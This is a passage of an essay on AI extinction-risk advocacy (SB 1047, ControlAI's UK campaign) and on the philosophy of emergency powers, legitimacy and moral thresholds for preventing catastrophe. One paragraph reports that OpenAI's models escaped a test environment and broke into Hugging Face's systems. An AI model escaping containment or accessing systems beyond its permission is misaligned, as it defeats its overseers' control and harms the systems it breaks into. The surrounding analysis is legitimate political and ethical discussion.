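Soares and a friend who helped draft California's SB 1047 disagree about whether blunt warnings help pass laws. Soares had advised the drafters to name extinction explicitly and to demand stronger powers. They didn't, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. The friend still thought the bill was too controversial, but Soares thought it was too timid. As evidence that politicians had missed the point, he cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said that regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said that it would entrench the existing companies. He argues that asking for annual reports looked suspicious, because people who really expected everyone to die would not ask for that. The friend later conceded that the book's endorsements were surprising, but added that an approach that worked in 2025 might not have worked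 in 2023.

Soares understates how strict the bill was. It would also have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down, and it would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. Newsom's stated objection, that it covered only the largest models, supports neither interpretation. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law from the same state senator, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The signing of SB 53 supports the friend's view of what could pass, but it doesn't address Soares's complaint that such laws do little to prevent extinction.

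People can be as blunt as Soares advises and still be polite. They can tell a senator that AI will probably kill everyone, and add that he needn't agree and that they can still cooperate on other matters. One critic objected to Soares's advice to present such beliefs as obvious, because listeners who find them far from obvious will wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots. Soares replied that nobody should pretend, and that it usually helps to consider what the listener already believes. Another reader accepted his advice on condition that people speak boldly only about what they actually think, which may be just that the threat is real and neglected. This leaves little to dispute, since a speaker can be plain about the danger and also acknowledge that many people disagree. Experiments on disruptive protest don't test this kind of bluntness, because blocking a road goes well beyond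 plain speech.

### What ControlAI's signatures are worth

Better evidence for bluntness comes from ControlAI, a campaign group that tells lawmakers directly that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Gabriel Alfour, who devised its campaign, wrote in early 2026 that many experts had warned him that politicians would not be receptive to talk of extinction or binding regulation. In little more than a year, ControlAI had briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 had backed its campaign. Alfour concluded that most of the lawmakers had never heard of the danger and needed very little persuading once they had. He blames their ignorance on "the Spectre", his name for a pattern in which people who fear extinction from AI keep finding defensible things to do other than tell the public and officials about it.

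A critic replied that only about 35 of the 112 were members of the House of Commons, which has 650 members. The rest were in the House of Lords or the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The critic also searched for statements on AI by five of the MPs and found that only one had spoken about superintelligence. Alfour answered that he had been refuting the claim that the subject was unmentionable, and that the campaign had also led to two debates in the Lords. He seems to have refuted that claim, but he also holds that much of the other work on AI safety is a form of avoidance. To support that, he would need to show that signatures lead to action and that the other work doesn't.

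The signatories, won over by blunt briefings, also agreed to a gentler statement with a fairly respectable request. In the text, which lgonza reproduces in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, they declared that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads had called the risk of extinction a global priority, and that superintelligent systems would compromise security. They then asked the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI. Luciana Berger, the peer leading the campaign, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success for her would also include significant investment in British AI.

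By May 2026 the number of supporters had risen to 125, including 93 at Westminster. About 46 of those were MPs, or 7% of the Commons, and the rest were peers. Of the lawmakers ControlAI met who were not already supporters, just under half signed afterwards. lgonza and a co-author, who declare a conflict of interest because their group collaborates with ControlAI, compared the campaign with eight others. ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year, against about 45 for Zero Hour, a climate campaign. But these rates measure only how fast a campaign gains supporters, whereas Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign ended, after three and a half years, with Britain passing the Climate Change Act.

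ControlAI then made a much bolder request, drafting a bill to ban superintelligence that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it. Their support is stronger evidence than the earlier signatures, because people with reputations to lose put their names to a ban. However, the government rejected the bill, and it is unlikely to get much further without government support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

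Two months later, the fear had become respectable. Burnham told MPs in November that AI was at a "tipping point" and that the world urgently needed guardrails, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that a Commons committee proposed a regulator with the power to pause high-risk training.

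ControlAI doesn't deserve all the credit for this. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (Mondaq, 2026) notes that Sobel's bill came after this and similar incidents. Even ControlAI's Andrea Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that an Anthropic engineer's resignation woke lawmakers up to the threat. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham's warning drew on talks with the heads of AI companies and briefings from the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Alfour had considered work at such institutes a distraction. The blunt campaigners had supporters and a draft bill ready when the incidents happened, but the prime minister relied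 on respectable technical advice.

The summer's incidents were also closer to a fire alarm than Yudkowsky had expected, since a head of government could afterwards voice the fear without losing face. But unlike a fire alarm, they did not make everyone respond at once. In September President Trump dismissed the idea that AI needed any guardrail beyond a strong and smart president.

### Honesty

None of these figures would matter if people who fear extinction have a duty to say so whatever the effect, as Alfour believes they do. He values honesty for its own sake, and thinks people who work on AI policy and expect a real risk of extinction are being dishonest if they don't make that abundantly clear. People have told Soares that he is dodging a painful choice between honesty and effectiveness. He mostly replies that honesty works, which is a different argument from Alfour's and could turn out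 to be false.

An adviser who drafts a rule on biological weapons can be honest without telling every official what else worries her. But if she says that such weapons are her main worry when her main worry is superintelligence, she is lying. If she merely lets a senator assume it, he still can't judge her advice properly, because he doesn't know what she wants the rule to achieve.

The argument from the stakes can't justify a duty of honesty. If survival overrides every limit, people should hide their fears whenever hiding them works better. Someone who believes she must be honest even then already accepts one moral constraint that the stakes do not outweigh.

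Even without any such constraint, experts would have a reason to be honest, because officials who can't assess a danger themselves have to rely on what experts tell them. An expert who hides her alarm to keep her influence makes the danger seem less serious to them, as the actors did for the students in the smoke-filled room. A minister whose hundred advisers all hid their alarm could reasonably conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

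## Legitimacy and emergency rule

A biologist who warns about dangerous laboratories despite her colleagues' ridicule still lets the health minister decide how to respond. If she persuades the army to close the laboratories against his wishes, she takes that decision away from him. Whether this wrongs anyone depends on what gave his government the right to decide, and on whether a government keeps that right while it fails to protect people from extinction.

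### Where a right to rule comes from

John Locke argued in 1690 that people are by nature free and equal, so nobody can hold political power over them without their open or tacit consent. Critics object that hardly anyone has ever agreed to be governed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that, for Locke, even a government with consent loses its authority if it oversteps natural law. He took the preservation of mankind to be the fundamental law of nature, so a government that knowingly let everyone die would forfeit its right to rule, though one that did its best and failed might not. But Locke thought that forfeited power returns to the people rather than passing to whoever saw the danger first.

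Other philosophers ground the right to rule in fair democratic procedure. Thomas Christiano defends democracy as the fairest way for equals to settle their disagreements, and Allen Buchanan argues that nobody may wield power over equals unless each has an equal say in who holds it. Suppose voters reject a tax to pay for deflecting an asteroid. On this view, the vote is fair even if the majority misjudged the danger, so the government keeps its right to rule even if the asteroid then kills everyone. But an equal say gives one country's voters a much weaker claim to decide whether humanity survives than to run their own country, because people in other countries will also die and had no vote.

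John Rawls held that using force on people who disagree deeply about religion and morality is justified only if officials act under a constitution whose essential parts all citizens, as free and equal people, could reasonably be expected to endorse. This standard is lower than justice, so a legitimate state can pass unjust laws. Citizens could reasonably endorse a constitution under which officials sometimes make fatal mistakes, because that happens under every constitution, but they could hardly endorse one that forbade officials to act against a plague until after the next election. On Rawls's view, then, a state that failed to prevent extinction could still have been legitimate, unless its basic rules had made the failure likely.

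Joseph Raz's theory depends more on results. Raz thought that an authority normally has a right to a person's obedience if following its orders would help her act on the reasons she already has better than following her own judgment would. Suppose that an epidemic agency's orders are right 70% of the time, and a citizen's own guesses are right 60% of the time. The agency has authority over her even though it is often wrong. If it starts denying that there is an epidemic and its orders are right only 40% of the time, it loses that authority. But a state that handles a danger badly may still have authority over the people who want to override it, if they would handle it worse.

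A government's failure to prevent extinction therefore weakens its claim to authority most on Raz's view and least on the procedural view. On either view, the right to decide does not pass automatically to someone else. Even if a general removes an incompetent minister who had no right to decide, the general still has to show that he has that right himself.

### Safety first

The theories so far barely address physical safety, which the political theorist Ross Mittiga considers more basic than consent or democracy. Mittiga's *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (2021) starts from Thomas Hobbes, who held that any power is legitimate if it can end the war of all against all and protect its subjects. The philosopher Bernard Williams agreed that order and safety are the first question of politics, but thought that a government must normally also rule in ways its subjects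 can accept. Building on both, Mittiga distinguishes two levels of legitimacy. A government has *foundational* legitimacy if it can keep its people safe now and in the future. It has *contingent* legitimacy if it uses its power acceptably, which today usually means democratically and with respect for individual rights.

He calls the second level contingent because ideas about acceptable power change. In the seventeenth century Robert Filmer argued that kings were legitimate if they could trace their descent from Adam. Governments also relax today's standards in emergencies, often without losing their legitimacy. Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, prisoners' right to have a court review their detention, during the American Civil War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, democracies postponed elections and banned meetings.

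In normal times a government can meet both standards. When a grave threat makes that impossible, Mittiga argues that safety must come first, because people have to be alive to vote or exercise any rights. In his view, democratic procedures and rights may then give way, and a government can lose legitimacy by insisting on them. The emergency measures must be necessary, have a reasonable chance of success, and go no further than the threat requires, and the government must not be the source of the danger. He therefore rejects the emergency measures that Chile's government took against protesters in 2019, because its own police had caused much of the violence and peaceful remedies were still available.

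Mittiga then applies the argument to climate change. If ordinary politics prevents adequate action, he thinks governments could justifiably restrict meat-eating, censor climate denial, bar some candidates from office and overturn referendums against carbon taxes. In his view, a government that fails to act on the climate is illegitimate however democratic it is. He also considers a dictatorship with an excellent climate policy illegitimate, but allows that this might change if abandoning liberal democracy were the only way to prevent collapse. He intends the argument as a warning that people who fear authoritarian rule should prevent the emergencies that would make it legitimate.

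The argument that living takes priority over living well is most convincing for extinction, which would also end democracy, and less convincing for smaller dangers. A pianist has to eat before she can play, but it doesn't follow that she should sell her piano for a slightly better diet. Similarly, democracy's need for some security doesn't show that a government should cancel elections to cut a risk from 2% to 1%.

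Mittiga's standard of safety is also very demanding. He writes that a government already seems to lack foundational legitimacy if it is so vulnerable that it could plausibly become unable to protect its citizens at any point. No government can protect its citizens from an all-out nuclear attack, so by this standard every government has been illegitimate for decades, and an elected parliament has no better claim to rule than a junta. His weaker version, that a government must at least not undermine its future security, is more plausible, but it condemns only governments that make a danger worse. Most governments that fail to stop a catastrophe will not clearly have done that.

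### Crisis and emergency

The political scientists Nomi Claire Lazar and Jeremy Wallace think that Mittiga confuses a crisis, which anyone can declare, with an emergency, which exists in law only after the proper authority has declared it. In *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation* (2025), they accept emergency powers only against dangers that are urgent, sudden and temporary, because only then is there no time to make laws in the normal way. Climate change is urgent, but it is neither sudden nor temporary. Those who want emergency powers to deal with it believe that democracy *will not* pass the necessary laws, rather than that it *cannot*, and Lazar and Wallace call this a refusal of democracy.

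Lazar and Wallace also fear what emergency powers lead to. The leaders of Germany's Weimar Republic, frustrated by political deadlock, repeatedly governed by emergency decree. By the time the Reichstag, the German parliament building, burned in February 1933, Germans had grown used to this, and a further decree suspended civil liberties and cleared the way for Hitler. Lazar and Wallace liken emergency powers in routine use to a loaded gun left on a table. People who make these powers routine to protect the climate can't choose who will use them next.

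Dictators may not even deliver results. Chinese officials have switched off air-quality monitors when pollution rose, or placed them where the air was clean, so the central government thought air quality was fine. Mueller (2023) finds it implausible that an authoritarian government would consist of neutral, rational technocrats free of special interests.

In *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, Mittiga (2025) agrees that emergency powers are dangerous and that only necessity can justify them, but he rejects the requirement that the danger be sudden and temporary. He says it would surely be an emergency if scientists discovered an asteroid that would very probably hit the Earth by the end of the century, and governments could stop it only by starting now and continuing for decades.

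The example shows that a slow danger can be as grave as a sudden one, but Lazar and Wallace can accept that. The government needs emergency powers if the rocket has to launch in three weeks and parliament needs three months, but not if the launch is in 2060, because parliament then has time to pass an asteroid law. They disagree with Mittiga only in the case where parliament has plenty of time and votes against the rocket. He allows emergency powers when "no other viable options remain", which could mean that the legislature is unable to act or that it is unwilling.

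If a parliament votes against acting on a danger that is certain, the objection that overriding the vote would be undemocratic seems weak, since the majority is imposing death on everyone who voted the other way. But parliaments usually reject warnings because they don't believe them, so whoever overrides the vote is also claiming to be a better judge of the evidence.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to about the record of dictatorships. Lazar and Wallace hold that democracies do better on climate change. Mittiga sees no clear advantage for either kind of government, and notes that annual global emissions have grown by more than half since states adopted the UN climate convention in 1992. Hafner-Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Confronting Our Common Enemy*, doubt that regime type is the main constraint, since fossil fuel interests can capture both democracies and autocracies.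 None of them presents evidence that dictatorship works better. This is a serious gap in the case for emergency rule, because anyone who proposes to suspend elections should have good reason to think it would help.

Mittiga now puts his hopes in disruptive protest and in citizens' assemblies with legal authority, ideally with members chosen by lot. He also denies wanting to ban people with unorthodox climate views from public office, though in 2021 he listed disqualifying people with a history of climate denial among the measures that necessity might justify. One can consistently think a measure permissible in some circumstances and not want it, but critics could hardly have known from the list that he didn't want this one. Lazar and Wallace (2025), in *A Reply to Our Critics*, answer that they don't endorse existing institutions either, and that democracy's strength is its ability to change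 them.

### Dictators, clauses and open lawbreaking

If emergencies sometimes require extra power, a constitution has to provide it without letting the holder keep it. The Roman Republic normally divided power between two consuls, who served for a year and could veto each other. When Rome was in great danger, a consul named a dictator, whom no other magistrate could veto and who by custom served for no more than six months. According to van den Berge's *Roman Dictatorship*, the first recorded dictator took office in 501 BC and another 87 dictatorships followed by 202 BC, about one every three and a half years. The office then went unused for 120 years, until Sulla revived it in 82 BC and used its powers against his personal enemies. Julius Caesar later made himself dictator for all time. Machiavelli blamed the two generals' ambition for this and thought the office itself had done Rome good.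 He said a true dictator served for a limited time and could not take authority away from the senate or the people.

Historians disagree about what kept the earlier dictators in check. Van den Berge follows the legal historian Marc de Wilde, who credits informal restraints more than legal ones. Benjamin Straumann argues that Roman emergency government remained subject to law; *The Safety of the People Is the Supreme Law*, in the New Rambler Review, discusses his book. If de Wilde is right, a modern state that copies the office without the customs that restrained it shouldn't expect the same results.

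The political scientists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino compared emergency systems in 2004. They stressed that in the Roman model, the people who declared the emergency did not receive the emergency powers themselves. Many modern constitutions have emergency clauses that try to preserve some of this separation, but Ferejohn and Pasquino found that established democracies rarely use them. Their legislatures usually pass ordinary statutes that lend the government special powers. The legislatures can supervise how these powers are used and later repeal the statutes.

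The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman suggested a way to make such powers expire. A simple majority of the legislature could maintain an emergency for about the first two months, but later renewals would need 60%, then 70%, then 80%. A government could then continue an emergency only if most of its opponents also supported extending it.

Tight limits on emergency powers can also delay disaster response. Schwab (2026) reports that sixteen American states have recently shifted emergency powers from governors to legislatures. In Kentucky, a governor's disaster declaration now lapses after thirty days unless the legislature meets to extend it. If its part-time members don't return, both the state's response and federal help will stall.

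Oren Gross, another legal scholar, proposed in 2003 that the law should stay as it is and that officials who must break it should have to admit it publicly. The public would then decide whether to punish, forgive or thank them. Lincoln came close to this in July 1861, when he told Congress that he had expanded the army by measures taken "whether strictly legal or not". Congress approved the measures in August. Gross's model keeps one emergency from permanently enlarging the government's legal powers, and it gives officials who expect to face a jury a reason to be careful.

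Gross's model works less well for existential risks. The public could judge Lincoln because it could see the war. If an official illegally prevents human extinction, people would only see life go on, just as they would if there had never been any danger. And if her action causes a catastrophe, there may be nobody left to put her on trial.

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, thought that law could not control emergencies at all. His *Dictatorship* (Schmitt, 1926) described modern dictatorship as an exceptional suspension of legal barriers. He had already defined the sovereign as the one who decides on the exception, that is, when normal law no longer applies. He argued that because nobody can list emergencies in advance, someone has to decide this without a rule to follow.

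He was right that no list can be complete, but a legislature or court can still review a president's decision after it is made. Lazar and Wallace say constitutional democracies work this way, with the government acting first and others deliberating afterwards. Lazar's earlier book, *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies*, also argues that even the most extreme constitutional powers do not leave a state entirely subject to one person's will. In May 2020, Ginsburg and Versteeg reported in *COVID-19 and the Bound Executive* that courts in many countries had checked whether governments followed the proper procedure and whether restrictions on rights were proportionate, and that legislatures and regional governments had also pushed back. Such checks are easier in a pandemic, because the information and the hospitals are spread around the country, than in a missile alert, when a president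 with ten minutes to respond decides alone.

### How often governments abuse emergency powers

States of emergency are common. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, count at least 137 countries that had one between 1985 and 2014. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations and classed 115 of them, or 13%, as unlawful. They found that autocratic governments broke their constitutions more often than democratic ones did, and that political turmoil led to unlawful emergencies more often than natural disasters did. The second finding makes sense, since a riot threatens a government's hold on power more than a flood does. Surprisingly, declarations were more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber had to approve them, perhaps because a government that faces more requirements has more of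 them to break.

A lawful state of emergency can still damage a democracy. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If the chance of decline in an ordinary year were 4%, it would be 7% under a state of emergency, so most emergencies would still pass without lasting harm. The estimate is unstable, since an earlier version of the study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), put the increase at 59%. Lührmann and Rooney also suggest that an emergency can be a symptom of democratic decline as well as a cause. A president who already intends to dismantle a democracy may declare an emergency as a first step, in which case the declaration causes less of the decline than the figure suggests.

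Emergency powers have sometimes outlasted the reasons for them. In September 1930, weeks after Rafael Trujillo became president of the Dominican Republic, a hurricane destroyed much of Santo Domingo. He took emergency powers and ruled the country until assassins killed him in 1961. On 30 March 2020, as V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* describes, Hungary's parliament let Viktor Orbán rule by decree without a time limit. The same law threatened up to five years in prison for some reporting about COVID-19. It ended in June, but the government declared another pandemic emergency in November and replaced that in May 2022 with an emergency over the war in Ukraine. France ended its two-year terrorism emergency in 2017 only after moving some of the powers into ordinary law.

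The effects of emergency rule can also outlast the emergency. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, India's government used emergency measures and a constitutional change in 2018 and 2019 to revoke the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir.

Some long states of emergency do little harm. American presidents have kept renewing the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979, and use it mainly for sanctions. Governments can also use too little power. *Executive Overreach and Underreach in the Pandemic* describes some leaders who pursued autocratic agendas and others who did almost nothing as people died. Studies that count abuses leave those deaths out. These studies show that emergency powers are risky, but they can't show whether the risk is worth taking to prevent extinction, because no government in the data faced that threat.

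### An emergency that never ends

Roman dictatorships and modern emergency laws are meant to end when the danger passes. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom considers a danger that doesn't pass. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which bring both benefit and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Atomic bombs need materials that are very hard to make, but nobody knew this until physicists worked out the details. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

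Nobody can uninvent a "black ball" technology, so the danger would last as long as people remembered how it worked. Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, no body can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation if they could. Bostrom counts the death of 15% of the world's population as devastation, so not every black ball would be an existential risk.

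Ordinary policing wouldn't be enough if individuals could get a weapon that could kill everybody. If one person in a million wanted to use it, that would be 8,000 people, and police who stopped 99.9% of them would miss eight. Bostrom therefore describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, computers screen the recordings, and officers intervene when someone appears to be building a forbidden device. Preventing states from destroying one another might also require effective global governance. Bostrom claims that the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger policing and global governance, which other reasons, including the danger of tyranny, might outweigh. He does not say that the world should adopt these measures now.

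None of the usual safeguards on emergency powers fits permanent surveillance meant to prevent a catastrophe. A six-month term is useless against a permanent danger. Ackerman's requirement that each renewal win a larger majority would eventually end the surveillance while the danger remained. Gross's model relies on the public to judge its officials freely, which is difficult when those officials can hear every conversation. Lazar and Wallace would say that this is not an emergency, and they seem to be right about a permanent system. Powers that never lapse are part of a country's constitution, whatever the government calls them, and have to meet the same standards as the rest of it. The surveillance might be legitimate if the public voted for it after a long debate and courts could punish officials who abused it. But if a government imposes it overnight because there is no time for debate,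 that reason can't justify keeping it for fifty years.

Even a system that begins legitimately could be abused later. If there is a 1% chance each year that somebody turns it against the population, the chance that this happens at some point is 39% over fifty years and 63% over a century. Earlier tyrannies fell to wars, revolts and quarrels over the succession. A ruler who can detect every conspiracy and has no foreign enemies may have little to fear from any of these, so the tyranny could last indefinitely. That would be an existential catastrophe under the wider definition of the term.

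In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan guesses that there is a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25% if it falls to one. If such a tyranny would be as bad as extinction, a single world government would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 25 percentage points to offset that risk. If it would be half as bad, 12.5 points would be enough. Someone who accepts these guesses could still choose the world government if they were nearly sure that a black ball is coming, but not if they thought the chance of one was 10%.

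Governments can also prepare for a civilization-destroying technology without watching everyone. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply made-to-order DNA, so fewer people would have the equipment to build a virus. A parliament can require this by ordinary law if it acts before anybody publishes instructions for building the virus.

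## Moral rules that give way to catastrophe

Even a legitimate parliament may not do whatever it likes to people. It may require companies to screen DNA orders, but it may not have an innocent biologist shot because she knows how to build the virus. Rules against killing, coercing and deceiving people protect individuals, and a majority can't vote that protection away. Once Häggström's president calculated that killing everyone in Germany was the better option, he needed a rule of this kind, and he needed to know whether it has an exception for catastrophe.

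These rules allow some killing. Police who shoot a man as he opens a vial of the virus are stopping an attacker, which requires no special exception. The rules can also allow acts that will kill innocent people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes a long tradition of distinguishing the deaths a person intends from those she only foresees, and of allowing people to redirect a threat from many towards a few. Suppose engineers can stop an asteroid from killing everyone only by breaking it up, and one fragment will destroy a town. Most defenders of moral constraints would let them do it. Shooting the biologist is harder to justify, because her death is the means of preventing the pandemic.

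### Absolutism and thresholds

Absolutists hold that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences. Immanuel Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", but he interpreted it more mildly to mean that justice should reign even if all the rogues in the world perished. Elizabeth Anscombe went further and thought that a truly moral person would not even consider killing the innocent to avert a disaster. Absolutism is attractive because it takes the victim seriously. On this view, the biologist's life belongs to her, and other people may not use it up to save themselves, even if there are eight billion of them.

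But if the pandemic is certain to kill everyone, it will kill her too. Some philosophers think it is less serious to hasten a death that is about to happen anyway, as when a mountaineer cuts the rope to a falling companion who is dragging him off the cliff. Extinction would always kill the victim anyway, so this is a strong reason to make an exception for preventing extinction. The reason weakens quickly if the catastrophe is only possible, because if there is a 10% chance of a pandemic, she would probably have lived.

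Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights limit what anyone may do to a person, even to prevent a larger number of rights violations. In a footnote, he left open whether rights may be violated to avoid catastrophic moral horror. The legal philosopher Michael Moore took up that question in a 1989 article on torture and called himself a threshold deontologist. As Larry Alexander explains in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), Moore thinks that nobody may kill or torture one innocent person to save two or three, but that doing so becomes permissible, and perhaps obligatory, if it would save enough people.

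The simplest version of threshold deontology applies the same threshold to every constraint. This is hard to believe, because a threshold of a million lives would forbid an official to tell a lie that saved 900,000. On a sliding scale, the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so one life might justify lying to a guard, a hundred might justify locking up a healthy person, and a million might justify a killing. These numbers are only illustrations, and nobody has shown how to choose them.

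### Hooker's duty to prevent disaster

Brad Hooker allows a similar exception for a different reason. He is a rule consequentialist, so he thinks an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would have the best results if nearly everyone accepted them. Those rules would forbid killing, stealing and lying. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), Hooker explains that they would also require people to prevent disaster, even if that meant breaking the other rules.

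Hooker allows an exception to a moral rule only when the difference in results is very large, because people have to learn the rules, live by them and trust one another to keep them. A rule against stealing with fifty exceptions would tempt everyone to think that one of them applied. This is his reply to the objection that if one exception improves the rules, more would improve them further, until the only rule left is to do whatever has the best results. He concedes that the word "disaster" is vague, and that what counts as one may depend on whether preventing it requires a lie or a killing. In *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, Woollard (2022) argues that this vagueness does not weaken the theory.

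A duty to prevent disaster could also require enormous sacrifices. Hooker thinks the burden of teaching people such a demanding rule limits how much it can require. *How Much is Rule-Consequentialism Really Willing to Give Up* (2016) disputes that this limit holds for existential risk, but argues that the resulting demands are less troubling than they sound, because removing persistent global harms also improves humanity's chances of survival.

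Hooker's test is useful because we have to consider what would happen if everyone had the same permission. Suppose that 1,000 people in each generation become convinced that they must kill somebody to save the world, and that one of them is right. Letting them all act would save eight billion people and kill 999 pointlessly, which seems worthwhile if the mistaken killings do no further damage. But if each mistaken killing has a one-in-999 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, perhaps by starting a war, together they will cause one on average, and the permission gains nothing. A rule consequentialist therefore has to ask how often people will misuse the permission and what happens when they do.

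### Supreme emergency

Political leaders have claimed this kind of exception in real wars. In December 1939 Winston Churchill wanted to mine the waters of neutral Norway to cut off Germany's supply of Swedish iron ore, and he told the Cabinet that the letter of the law must not stand in the way in a "supreme emergency". Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, turned the phrase into a doctrine with two conditions. The danger must be imminent, with no other way left to resist it, and it must be of an unusual and horrifying kind, such as the enslavement or massacre of a people. Soldiers often say they have no other way to resist, but under this doctrine a country that faces only the loss of a province or a heavy indemnity may not attack civilians to avoid it.

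By this standard Churchill was far too early. The Allied armies had not yet fought a battle, and he wanted a quick victory. Britain laid the mines on 8 April 1940, and Germany, which had known of the British plans for months, invaded Norway the next day. Many Norwegian soldiers died, Germany occupied the country, and the ore shipments to Germany continued.

Walzer thinks the real emergency lasted from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942, when Hitler's armies were winning everywhere. Bombers were Britain's only means of attacking Germany, but an official inquiry in 1941 found that only about a third of the crews who thought they had hit their target had come within five miles of it. In November 1940 the air force told its crews to aim at the centre of a city, and by early 1942 it had ordered them to aim at built-up areas rather than dockyards or aircraft factories. Walzer accepts that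 British leaders could override the rights of German civilians while a Nazi victory was close and Britain had nothing else to fight with.

Walzer condemns the bombing that came later, when Soviet and American forces offered another way to win. He considers the destruction of Dresden in February 1945 unjustified, as Vasconcelos (2015) also notes. Since Bomber Command dropped about nine tenths of its bombs after 1942, the exception covers little of a campaign that killed some 300,000 Germans. Walzer also rejects the defence of Hiroshima that the atomic bomb saved more lives than it took, because he thinks the alternative has to be a horror on the scale of a Nazi victory, and he did not think the United States faced one in August 1945.

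Walzer's two conditions describe the danger but don't establish that the proposed atrocity would avert it. The inaccuracy that led the air force to bomb cities also limited the damage it did in 1940 and 1941, and it is doubtful that those raids prevented a German victory. Walzer's argument is also in some tension with his writing on terrorism, which he describes as the random killing of civilians for a political purpose and condemns without exception. The early raids seem to fit that description.

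The enemy may also claim the same exception, a difficulty Waldron considers in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, where he asks what kind of stakes should count. German commanders in 1945 could have believed that defeat meant the destruction of their people, since their government kept telling them so. If sincere belief is enough, fanatics can use the exception. Requiring the belief to be true is safer in theory, but a leader who is wrong about the danger will still think the exception applies.

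Walzer allows a single nation to invoke supreme emergency, though "not without hesitation and worry". He admits that he can't fully explain why a nation may kill innocent people to save itself when an individual may not. Primoratz, in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, prefers a narrower exception that applies only when a people faces extermination or expulsion from its land. Preventing an existential catastrophe would largely avoid Walzer's problem, because no nation would be killing foreigners to save only itself.

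The condition of imminence needs to be adjusted somewhat for existential risks. Governments must start to deflect an asteroid like Mittiga's decades ahead, so their last chance to act comes while the danger is still distant. Walzer requires imminence because people must first use every other means, so the last chance should matter more than the date of impact. This does not justify acting before the last chance, and anyone who claims that it has come must show that nothing less harmful would work, which Churchill could not have shown in 1939.

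### Dirty hands

Walzer insists that the victims' rights remain in full force even when a leader is right to override them. Philosophers say such a leader has dirty hands, a term taken from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. He did what he ought to have done and is still guilty of a wrong. In a 1973 article, Walzer imagined a politician who orders the torture of a captured rebel to find bombs hidden around a city. Walzer wanted the politician to give the order while believing it was wrong, and to feel guilty afterwards. *Even Dirtier Hands in War* (2015) connects the problem of dirty hands with supreme emergency.

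The claim that someone acted rightly and is guilty can be defended, because people often owe something after a justified breach of duty. A woman who breaks a promise to a friend so that she can drive an injured man to hospital still owes the friend an explanation and perhaps an apology. Killing the biologist would leave the killer owing far more, because the biologist did nothing to deserve death and never agreed to it. The claim that the killing was wrong and the killer admirable is harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that it gives no guidance to someone choosing between avoiding the wrong and earning the praise.

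Because of this debt, those responsible should admit what they did, compensate the family, submit to an inquiry and stop as soon as the emergency ends. If the killing saved everyone, the public should pay part of the compensation, since it benefited too. After the war the British government did not give Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, the peerage that other commanders received. Walzer saw this as an indirect admission that bombing cities had been wrong. It was a poor one, because Harris had carried out a policy his government had approved, and denying him a peerage did nothing for the families in Hamburg or Dresden.

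A person who expects to owe such a debt also has a reason to look harder for an alternative. But guilt doesn't guarantee good judgment, because a fanatic can feel terrible about a killing that achieved nothing.

### Why a million?

Alexander's main objection to threshold deontology is that any threshold is arbitrary. Why should saving 1,000 lives justify torturing an innocent person when saving 900 would not? *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (Hurd 2018) restates Alexander's charge that thresholds are alien to the theory and are added only to escape devastating counterexamples.

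The lack of an exact threshold is not very damaging by itself. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men are clearly bald. Similarly, killing to save two people would clearly be impermissible, killing to save everyone might clearly be permissible, and there may be a range of unclear cases in between.

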